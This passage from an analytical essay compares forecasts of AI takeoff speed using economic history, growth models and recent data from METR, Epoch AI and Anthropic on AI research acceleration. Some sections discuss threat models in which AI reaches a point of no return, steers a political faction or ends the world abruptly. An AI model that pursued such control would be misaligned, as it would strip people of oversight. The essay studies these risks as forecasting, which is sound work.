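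5. Break the change in world growth into faster growth within regions and changes in their shares. Then check whether the regional breaks and adoption dates can reproduce the total without any further acceleration.

The last step needs regional output estimates going back well before 1800, and for most of the world these are too rough. Nobody in the debate between Erdil, Christiano and Garfinkel carried out this step.

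The relevant result depends on the claim being tested. Whether mechanisation changed how growth worked in Britain is a question about the leading country, so a smooth world total is hardly relevant to it. Evidence from the countries that followed is more relevant to whether poorer countries can industrialise within a generation. The world total is the right series for measuring how much warning the whole world had before its output began to double every few decades, even if the total's gradual rise came entirely from sudden changes in one country after another. The same choice arises whenever a small region, industry or automated sector grows much faster than the rest of the economy.

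## Applying the method to forecasts of AI takeoff

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on output or capability grow from modest to very large. Forecasters who disagree about how abrupt it will be mostly rely on the same economic history. They disagree partly because they measure different things, extend different trends and compare AI with different parts of the past.

### Fast growth and discontinuous growth

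A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. Suppose world output grows by 3% a year and its growth rate rises in proportion to output. The next doubling takes about 17 years, and each later one takes half as long as the last. Annual growth reaches 30% after 30 years and 300% only three years later. The relation between output and its growth rate never changes, and the path passes the doubling test at every length. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such a path to Mount Everest, which is dangerous to ski down even though its face has no sudden steps.

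A discontinuity can also be small. If growth jumped overnight from 3% to 4% and stayed there, the growth rate would have a clear break, but output would still take about 18 years to double.

The usual names for takeoff scenarios obscure this difference. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano used "slow takeoff" for a scenario in which AI transforms the world economy within years. He argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems already matter a great deal before the most powerful ones arrive. In a debate about the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that "sooner" is true only relative to the arrival of superintelligence (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to arrive later, so they also expect large effects to be further from today.

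### Christiano's argument from output

Christiano argues that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build AI that is merely very powerful. Growth would therefore pass through 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%. Developers try to make each system as useful as they can, and if a system could take over the world, a weaker version would have been worth building some months earlier for the profits alone.

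In the 2021 debate, Christiano described total progress as x + y, where x is the human contribution and y is the AI contribution. While y is small, its fast growth hardly affects the total. Total progress speeds up noticeably around the point where the two are equal. A forecaster can then estimate the length of the takeoff from how long AI takes to double its impact, which Christiano put at about a year rather than weeks. He compared this with human culture, which overtook biological evolution when the two were equally fast, not when culture had become infinitely fast.

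The result could still be extreme. Christiano suggested that after AI has doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the pattern continued, these and all later doublings would together take no more than a year.

Christiano's argument depends on using total output as the series and continuous acceleration as the trend. He chose the doubling test's factor of four so that failing it would break any plausible historical precedent, and he still gave about a 30% chance that output would double in one year without first doubling over four years. Calling him a believer in slow takeoff could easily obscure how likely he thinks the alternative is.

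### Yudkowsky's argument from capability

Yudkowsky expects world output to stay near its trend until the world ends abruptly. His main forecast never includes a year of 3,000% growth, because nobody would be alive to produce or measure the output. He thinks the economy returns to its trend after most disturbances, and that regulation and slow adoption would keep even impressive AI from changing it much. He pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would save almost no time when testing and approval take years.

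Capability could cross a threshold. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment that humans have, but it does not get them even part of the way to the Moon. Yudkowsky also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny change in design can have an enormous effect. Over 10,000 generations, a group of neutrons almost disappears if each produces 0.999 successors on average, but grows about 22,000-fold if each produces 1.001.

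The comparison proves that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but AI research differs from a reactor in one important way. Humans keep supplying improvements even when AI's contribution is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose each improvement enables AI to find m further improvements of the same size. Each human improvement then leads to a total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

At m = 0.5, AI doubles the output of human researchers, and at m = 0.9 it multiplies that output by ten. If m rises slowly, research speeds up visibly before the process becomes self-sustaining, as Christiano expects, but if one new idea takes m from 0.1 to 1.1, there is almost no warning. The dispute is partly about the size of the steps in AI research, and world output is a poor measure of them.

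Christiano doubted that regulation could hide all of AI's economic effects until a world-ending system arrived. Factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors can all be improved, and he thought it improbable that every government would block those improvements, though some might. He also argued that if a world-ending system could appear without warning, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear without warning too.

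### Why ordinary growth cannot settle the dispute

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect output to look normal for a while, so normal output is weak evidence for either view. Suppose the chance of ordinary growth in a given year is 95% on Christiano's view and 99% on Yudkowsky's. After ten ordinary years, someone who started at even odds should favour Yudkowsky's view by only about 60 to 40. A year of 10% growth driven by AI would be much stronger evidence. Christiano thought such a year very likely before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that it would sound more like Christiano's forecast than his own, unless it was a rebound from a pandemic.

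Christiano wanted a test that would come sooner. He complained that Yudkowsky treated surprising advances as support for his view without predicting them beforehand. As an example, he guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or advanced sharply within two. They ended the conversation without agreeing on a bet. Product revenue is still a better series than world output for an early test, because a jump in one product's revenue is visible years before it could affect world output.

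They also disagreed about which past cases to learn from. In a later discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, the AI researcher Rohin Shah suggested starting from the share of technologies that caused a sudden large change. If that share is one in twenty, the starting probability for AI is 5%, and a forecaster should change it only because of a specific fact about AI. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, replied that we already know such a fact, because AI researchers are trying to build general intelligence, which has taken over the world once before, in humans. He thought forecasters should therefore stop relying on the rate for all technologies.

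Choosing a group of cases raises the same problem as choosing a reference period. Shah's group is large, but AI may not belong in it. Bensinger's is more relevant but contains only one case, so it provides little evidence about how often general intelligence arrives suddenly or how long the change takes when humans build it on purpose. Shah also saw no reason to treat the brain as different in kind from existing neural networks.

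### What Hanson and Garfinkel take from history

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected an AI revolution to be gradual, like the farming and industrial revolutions, with many people building on one another's inventions over decades or centuries. This is compatible with his idea of a next growth mode in which the economy doubles in days or weeks, since many small inventions can still add up to much faster growth.

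The estimated length of the transition depends on which precedent we use. Relative to today's doubling time of about 23 years, a transition as quick as the arrival of farming would take three months, and one as quick as the arrival of industry would take four to five years. The slower industrial transition in Hanson's flexible model gives 11 years. The longest estimate is more than 40 times the shortest, although all three come from the same two events.

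Such a transition would be unlikely to pass the doubling test. For the doubling time to fall from 23 years to two weeks in steps of no more than a factor of four, output would have to double at least four times in between, a sixteenfold increase. Hanson's argument therefore depends on a trend model in which growth is constant within each era, and on the assumption that two past transitions are enough to predict a third.

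Ben Garfinkel's argument depends on a reference period that ends before the industrial revolution. He found almost no good evidence that growth accelerated during that period, so he does not extend an accelerating curve into this century. This removes one reason to expect explosive growth, but it does not affect arguments about what AI itself could do. A technology that replaced human workers might change how economies grow, whether or not that had ever changed before.

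### An automated sector, year by year

In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Christiano described how AI might change total output if an automated part of the economy doubled every one to two years. Once that part made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to yearly growth, and one or two years later it would add about 10.

The first figure is the sector's share of the economy times its growth rate. With continuous compounding, a sector that doubles every year grows at 69% and one that doubles every two years grows at 35%. If the sector makes up a tenth of the economy, these rates add 6.9 and 3.5 percentage points to overall growth, and 5 is roughly in the middle.

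The table continues the example for a sector that doubles every 18 months while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. Total output is 100 in year 0.

| Year | Automated sector | Rest of the economy | Automated share | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.6 | 80.0 | 2% | 4.1% |
| −2 | 4.0 | 84.8 | 4% | 5.5% |
| 0 | 10.0 | 90.0 | 10% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 15.9 | 92.7 | 15% | 11.1% |
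| 2 | 25.2 | 95.5 | 21% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 40.0 | 98.3 | 29% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 63.5 | 101.3 | 39% | 24.5% |
| 5 | 100.8 | 104.3 | 49% | 30.4% |
| 6 | 160.0 | 107.5 | 60% | 36.3% |
| 8 | 403.2 | 114.0 | 78% | 46.5% |

Neither part of the economy ever grows at a faster rate than before, so the whole acceleration comes from the faster-growing sector's rising share. Four years before that sector reaches a tenth of the economy, total growth is about one percentage point above normal, which a good year could also produce. Nine years later, total growth is ten times the normal rate.

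Total output never doubles within a year in this example, because its fastest-growing part grows by only 59% a year. Christiano's best-known doubling test, which uses four-year and one-year doublings, therefore gives no result unless the sector itself accelerates. His companion test, which uses eight-year and two-year doublings, does give a result. The first two-year doubling begins in the middle of year 6, and the economy passes easily because output grew 3.4-fold over the previous eight years. With 16-year and four-year doublings, the economy narrowly fails, because output grew only 1.93-fold over the 16 years before the first four-year doubling.

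Changing the sector's growth rate changes these results.

| Sector doubles every | Total growth in the year after it reaches a tenth | Years from a tenth to half of output | Growth over the 8 years before the first two-year doubling | Growth over the 4 years before the first one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6.8% | 6.9 | no such doubling | no such doubling |
| 18 months | 8.6% | 5.1 | 3.4-fold, passes | no such doubling |
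| 12 months | 12.7% | 3.3 | 1.9-fold, fails | no such doubling |
| 7.6 months | 22.7% | 2.1 | 1.4-fold, fails | 2.2-fold, passes |
| 6 months | 32.7% | 1.6 | 1.4-fold, fails | 1.7-fold, fails |

Christiano's range of doubling times, one to two years, includes both passes and failures. With a doubling time of two years, the economy passes at every interval length, but with a doubling time of one year it narrowly fails the eight-year and two-year version. A sector that doubles every 7.6 months (tripling each year) passes the famous four-year and one-year version but fails the eight-year and two-year one, so a forecaster who says that takeoff will be slow in Christiano's sense should specify the interval lengths.

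### How much the sector depends on everything else

The calculation so far adds the two parts of the economy together. But AI services need electricity, buildings, equipment and customers, and an abundant service is worth less when the things people use with it remain scarce. Christiano thought this dependence and the likely growth rates made a fast takeoff, as he defined it, unlikely.

One way to include dependence is to assume that the price of AI services falls just fast enough to keep the sector at a tenth of total spending. If A and R are the outputs of the automated sector and the rest, relative to year 0, total output is

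Y = A^0.1 × R^0.9

A stronger form of dependence is

1/Y = 0.1/A + 0.9/R

In this version, even unlimited AI output could raise the total only about 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11) above what it would have been if AI output had kept pace with the rest.

| Year | Growth if the sectors add up | Growth with a constant share | Growth with strong dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
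| 2 | 14.6% | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 19.1% | 7.6% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 7.6% | 3.5% |

The automated sector doubles every 18 months in every column. The three economies grow at similar rates in the first year, but by year 5 one is growing explosively and growth in another has nearly returned to normal. Early growth figures are therefore a poor guide to how a takeoff will end. A better sign is whether the sector's share of spending keeps rising as its services become cheaper.

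### Is output the right thing to measure?

Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that these growth paths are possible but denies that growth measures what matters most. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that people who worry about AI should care about the point of no return, when humans lose most of their ability to reduce the danger. AI capabilities cause both that point and faster growth, but the two may result from different capabilities and follow them after different delays. He compares predicting AI from economic output to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperature, which treats the effect as though it were the cause.

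Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return could come before growth accelerates. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than a great many workers, and companies have to build factories and win customers from established rivals. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to steer a political faction. Conquest can also be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. Rival governments might keep their best AI to themselves instead of selling it. Kokotajlo presents these as possibilities and accepts that growth could also accelerate years before the point of no return.

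Two of his scenarios show how the doubling test could mislead. In one, useful AI spreads for years with little effect on output, while people see the danger coming and many competing groups have advanced systems. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300%, so the economy fails the test despite plenty of warning. In the other, a government gathers the country's computers and suddenly creates an AI as capable as a human, at a cost of $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to change the economy quickly. Output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and the economy passes the test even though the decisive change was sudden.

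Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give warning and whether many groups have similar AI. These conditions are closer to what he cares about, but observers could easily disagree about whether they hold.

A reply to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to Kokotajlo's example of European conquest before world output accelerated, pointing out that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700. It uses Maddison's figures for the United Kingdom, where population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. On this view, output was a good warning sign, and Kokotajlo missed it by looking at the world total instead of the leading region.

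The reply is partly right, because a world total hides growth in a small leading economy. But much of England's population growth before 1700 was recovery from the plague, so the middle figure exaggerates how far Britain had departed from its earlier trend. Also, Spain conquered Mexico, not Britain. Choosing a better region would not help if the most capable AI were never sold.

In his work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson defines takeoff without using economic output. He defines it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives his probabilities for its length, assuming AI reaches the second stage by 2100.

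| Length of takeoff | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Using the same model, Davidson gives a 50% or a 30% chance of a takeoff shorter than three years, depending on which tasks he counts. He expects AI to automate its own research early, so by the time it could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, it would already be speeding up AI research considerably. A takeoff measured across the whole economy therefore starts late. His measure is also harder to observe than output, because no statistical agency records which tasks AI could readily do.

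### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments about whether AI could raise growth about tenfold. It defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%. Comparing output with that peak excludes rebounds from a fall in output, which worried Yudkowsky.

Their main argument is that AI would turn labour into something people can build. An economy can use its output to make more machines, but not to make more workers on demand. If machines could do all the work, every input would grow through investment. In their simplest model, output is

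Y = A × K^β

where A is productivity and K is the stock of machines, including AI. Productivity also grows through investment, but new ideas become harder to find. The number λ measures how strongly research spending speeds up the discovery of ideas, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic if

λ/φ + β > 1

If doubling the machines doubles output, β is 1 and the condition always holds. With their estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, growth is still hyperbolic when β is as low as 0.68.

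They also showed that explosive growth does not require new ideas at all. In a model with constant technology, growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here c is the cost of building an AI system that does one worker's job, and s is the share of output that people save and invest. Computer prices in 2023 and an estimate of how much computation the brain performs imply that c is about $15,000. Then s would have to be about 20%, an ordinary saving rate for a Western country.

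That result is sensitive to its assumptions. If c were $30,000, the required saving rate would rise to 32%. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot costs about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, people would have to save 83% of output. Robots would probably become cheaper with mass production, and many jobs don't require a physical body. But Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that equipment wears out slowly. If it lost 30% of its value each year, they estimate that people would have to save 40% of output even with the cheap AI workers.

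Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They thought regulation could prevent it, though probably only if governments around the world coordinated for a long time. They acknowledged that they were likely more sympathetic to the idea than most economists.

### Land then, labour now

*Explosive growth from substitution*, a later essay, tries to ground this argument in the industrial revolution, building on the finding by Bouscasse and colleagues that English production came to depend much less on land. The essay argues that towns and early industry grew from 1600 to 1800, but scarce land held them back. Steam then let producers replace land with coal and machines, and growth took off. Labour is the scarce input today, and AI might let producers replace it in the same way.

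The essay claims that this substitution would have been enough to cause the takeoff even without other productivity growth. That goes further than the study, where productivity growth also rose.

The two cases can be compared with a standard growth model. If α is labour's share of income and the number of workers is constant, then in the long run

growth of output = growth of productivity ÷ α

This is the rule that Kremer used for population, with labour in place of land. Suppose productivity grows by 1% a year.

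| Labour's share of income | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 3% | 33% |

In the study, the importance of land fell by almost half. If labour's share fell in the same proportion, from 60% to 32%, long-run growth would rise from 1.7% to 3.1%. If productivity growth also increased 2.5-fold, as in the study, growth would reach 7.8%. A rough repeat of the industrial revolution would therefore more than quadruple growth but leave it far below 30%. Explosive growth would require producers to replace labour much more completely than the English replaced land.

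Building the machines takes time too. If an economy's capital is worth three years of output and it saves a fifth of its output, its capital grows by less than 7% a year, before subtracting wear and tear. For a similar reason, *Explosive growth from substitution* rejects forecasts in which software alone causes an economic explosion. It predicts that AI will speed up its own development, but that the need for physical equipment will make the effect on growth gradual.

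Labour's share of income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s. The essay also acknowledges that labour has far more varied uses than farmland had, and that people may spend their extra income on things like health care that still need workers. It suggests measuring how much labour the whole AI supply chain uses, from chip factories to power stations, which it says no one has seriously attempted. An AI company's own payroll would understate labour's share. If the company spends 20% of its revenue on wages and 80% on supplies, and half the cost of those supplies ultimately goes to workers, labour's share is 60%. A fall in that figure would be early evidence for the substitution argument, even while AI was too small to affect total output.

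### The case for slow diffusion

In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) accepts that AI may be as important as steam or electricity but expects its full effects to take time, because businesses have to reorganise before they get much out of a technology with so many uses. Nicholas Crafts found that steam contributed little to British growth until after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. Computers raised productivity sooner and by more than steam had at a similar stage, so Kishtainy thinks AI's effects may also come sooner, though AI's contribution had been modest when he wrote.

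This is the automated-sector example with a slower-growing sector. If the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, a sector that doubles every ten years takes about 119 years to go from 0.1% of output to 10%. A sector that doubles every 18 months takes about 11 years. The history of steam is good evidence that a new technology can be important for decades before it affects total growth, but the delay depends on how fast the sector grows. Both Kishtainy and Christiano would expect a small effect on productivity today.

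They differ more about what happens once AI is a large part of the economy. Kishtainy cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that most of the conditions for runaway growth were far from met. Much of the economy is physical, and machines would have to learn tasks such as cutting hair and comforting crying toddlers before they could take over all of it. In the earlier example's terms, this is a claim of strong dependence, in which cheap AI raises output until the remaining human work limits growth.

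New jobs could also keep labour's share from falling. Kishtainy draws on work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who distinguish technologies that replace workers from those that create tasks for them. Mechanised weaving ruined the hand-loom weavers, but later technologies created jobs for engineers and telephone operators, and from the middle of the nineteenth century wages rose along with productivity. Recent AI has mostly aimed at replacing workers, which would support the substitution argument if it continued. Even so, the earlier pattern gives reason to doubt that automating today's tasks would be enough for explosive growth. People would also have to be unable to find new tasks that they do better or more cheaply than machines.

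## Testing recent AI and economic data for a break

If AI changes economic growth, the change should appear in what AI systems can do and what customers pay for them before it appears in total output. Researchers now track both, but their series cover only a few years and a few dozen AI models, compared with six centuries for British output. With so little data, the choice of baseline and trend model alone can determine whether a break appears.

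### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Its researchers time such people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, or estimate how long they would take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how hard the work is, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

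In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and fitted exponential trends from different starting years.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

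Extended for two years, the slowest trend on the new tasks implies 13-fold growth and the fastest about 300-fold.

The start date matters so much partly because progress stalled in 2023. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November version had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled every 151 days on average if we count from the March version, but every 116 days if we count from the November version.

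METR's trends also overlap. The trend from 2019 includes all the fast progress since 2024, so comparing its doubling time of 196.5 days with the 88.6 days since 2024 understates the change. It is better to split the series once, at the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Starting from METR's 2019 estimate, which Globaia gives as 2 seconds, the horizon doubled about every 260 days before the split and every 116 days after it, so growth became a little over twice as fast.

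Whether this is a break depends on the trend model. The change is a clear break from a trend of constant exponential growth since 2019. But if the growth rate rises with the horizon raised to a power b, as in Roodman's equation for output, a b of about 0.17 is enough to explain the change without a break. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted much better than a hyperbola, but that comparison used AI models released up to March 2025, so it left out much of the fast progress.

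The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On the new set, the two GPT-4 estimates fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. The trend from 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. If so, some of the faster growth reflects the change in tasks rather than improvement in the models.

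### The March correction and the limit of the task set

METR finds each model's horizon by fitting a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a March 2026 post, METR explained that its software had mistakenly penalised steep curves. The mistake raised the estimated horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so it exaggerated the growth in horizons.

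The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's did not change, the doubling time would rise from 116 to 122 days. The correction slightly reduces the acceleration but does not remove it.

The limit of the task set causes more trouble. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but reasonable changes to the analysis give very different figures:

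- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available cuts the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference comes almost entirely from the model's high scores on a handful of machine-learning tasks.
- Adjusting for errors in the human times cuts it to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR considers this adjustment very uncertain.
- Changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success cuts it to 9 hours. The model's score improves, but its estimated horizon falls, because the curve no longer has to be shallow to allow for a few failures on easy tasks.

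At a doubling time of 131 days, the first of these changes moves the model more than three months along the trend, and errors of that size are too large to date a break to a particular season.

The problem gets worse beyond the longest tasks. With β at about 0.6, roughly the value that METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply, a model with a 16-hour horizon would pass half of all 16-hour tasks and a model with a 32-hour horizon would pass 60%. Even if all 31 long tasks took 16 hours, doubling the horizon would change the number passed by only about three, a difference that chance could produce. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimates in this range cannot show whether the trend has bent upward, bent downward or continued.

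### Epoch's break in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. It can still measure progress after any one benchmark becomes too easy, but its scale depends on a statistical model of the benchmarks' difficulty. Treating a constant number of points a year as steady progress is therefore an assumption, as is treating a constant percentage increase in output as steady growth.

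Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15, according to its newsletter. The index goes back only to December 2021, and Epoch warns that its estimates from before 2023, which cover about half of the baseline period, are highly uncertain.

In a fuller comparison, Epoch AI fitted eight trend models to each version of its data. One was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models. A third allowed one bend if that improved the Bayesian information criterion.

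In one version of the data, Epoch drew straight lines between successive record scores and used the interpolated value for each day. This keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, but it turns a few records into many apparent observations. For example, 20 records over three years would become about 1,100 daily values. A bend that adds two parameters would have to reduce the squared errors by 26% to pass the test on the 20 records, but by only 1.3% on the daily values. The daily values are not independent, so a bend could pass easily even if the evidence for it is weak. Epoch reports that its main conclusions held in all four versions of the data.

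| Baseline | Trend model | Points per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to April 2024 | One line with one bend | 8, then 15 | Progress nearly doubled |
| Models without reasoning | A separate line for each kind of model | 6 and 14 | Reasoning models improved over twice as fast |
| Best models since September 2024 | One straight line | 14 | No further acceleration |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI, which starts its faster trend with OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024, five months after the bend in April. Reasoning models cannot have caused progress before they existed, but joining the records with straight lines would spread a jump in September over the preceding months. The second row also compares kinds of model rather than periods, and companies probably put less effort into ordinary models once reasoning models did better.

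METR's horizons show a smaller, later acceleration of 40% in October 2024. Both series show progress speeding up in 2024, but they cover many of the same models, so they are only partly independent evidence. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI acknowledges that its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single bend, whereas real accelerations might be more continuous. A gradual acceleration through 2024 could produce either date.

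On the index of public models, then, progress broke upward in 2024 and has since been steady at the faster rate.

### Progress inside Anthropic since October 2025

Public series leave out models that companies have not released. METR studied unreleased models at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

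The baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it starts at about the time of Epoch's break. If Anthropic's earlier progress resembled that of the whole field, its current rate is about 3.5 times the rate before April 2024. Comparing the current rate with the moving baseline captures only the latest part of that rise. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 1.3 times the measured baseline, the acceleration shrinks from 1.9-fold to about 1.5-fold.

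The result also depends on which models are included. The estimate was 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with that model, and rose to 1.9 when METR added newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

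More years of data will make it easier to tell a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate. Suppose the old trend was 14 points a year. A single jump of about 13 points would make the first year's gain 1.9 times the old rate, but the average over two years would be only about 1.45 times the old rate. If the rate itself has risen, the average will stay near 1.9 times.

A higher but steady rate is even harder to distinguish from one that is still climbing. If progress jumped to 1.9 times its old rate in October 2025, the first six months produced as much progress as 0.95 years at the old rate. If it instead climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old rate, those six months produced about 0.73 years' worth. Both paths produce 1.9 years' worth over the full year. With an old rate of 14 points a year, they differ by about 3 points at the midpoint, which is similar to the error in Epoch's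 scores for individual models. But progress is now almost 50% faster on the second path than on the first.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify and promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

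### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Faster progress alone does not show that AI is the cause, since more staff, money or computing power could also produce it. Anthropic uses a factor of two as its standard for how much AI speeds up the work. In August it publicly reported a significant effect, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document called an overall figure above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgment that the public version understated the acceleration.

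No available measurement can distinguish an acceleration of 1.97, which falls just short of the standard of two, from one of 2.03, which just passes it. The later estimate of 1.9 is also too imprecise to show whether the standard was met. If its error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true acceleration exceeds two is a little under 40%. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

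METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That is below the standard, although the total speedup of about 1.9 times is close to it.

Measures of individual productivity give much higher figures. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence. The estimates could still be compatible with the benchmark result. If AI made half the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

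Code output suggests a smaller effect than the polls do. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several economic models and inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before, so it would be too high if agents write more lines than a person would for the same task. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

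An experiment that compared work with and without AI would avoid these problems, but it is becoming hard to run. METR (2026) tried one with software developers, but a growing number refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refuse are likely to include the developers who gain most from AI, so METR thinks its results probably understate the speed-up.

Even a reliable twofold speed-up would not establish a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. If AI doubled the speed of research once, with no further effect, progress would settle at a higher constant rate. In a feedback loop, each gain in capability would raise the rate again while staff and compute grew as before. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during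 the study, and it is not confident in this finding.

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether the acceleration of a capability score is itself increasing, which means a positive third derivative. Orban tried the test only on simulated data, where it raised a false alarm 15% of the time at high noise. A more serious weakness is that exponential growth at a constant rate also has a positive third derivative, so a positive result does not show that the growth rate is rising. Comparing percentage growth rates across periods of similar length is simpler and tests directly whether the rate has risen.

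Predictions are also useful because nobody can adjust them afterward to fit the data. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, although METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3.

### AI revenue

Revenue is closer to economic output than any AI benchmark is. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. This is a large acceleration compared with constant exponential growth.

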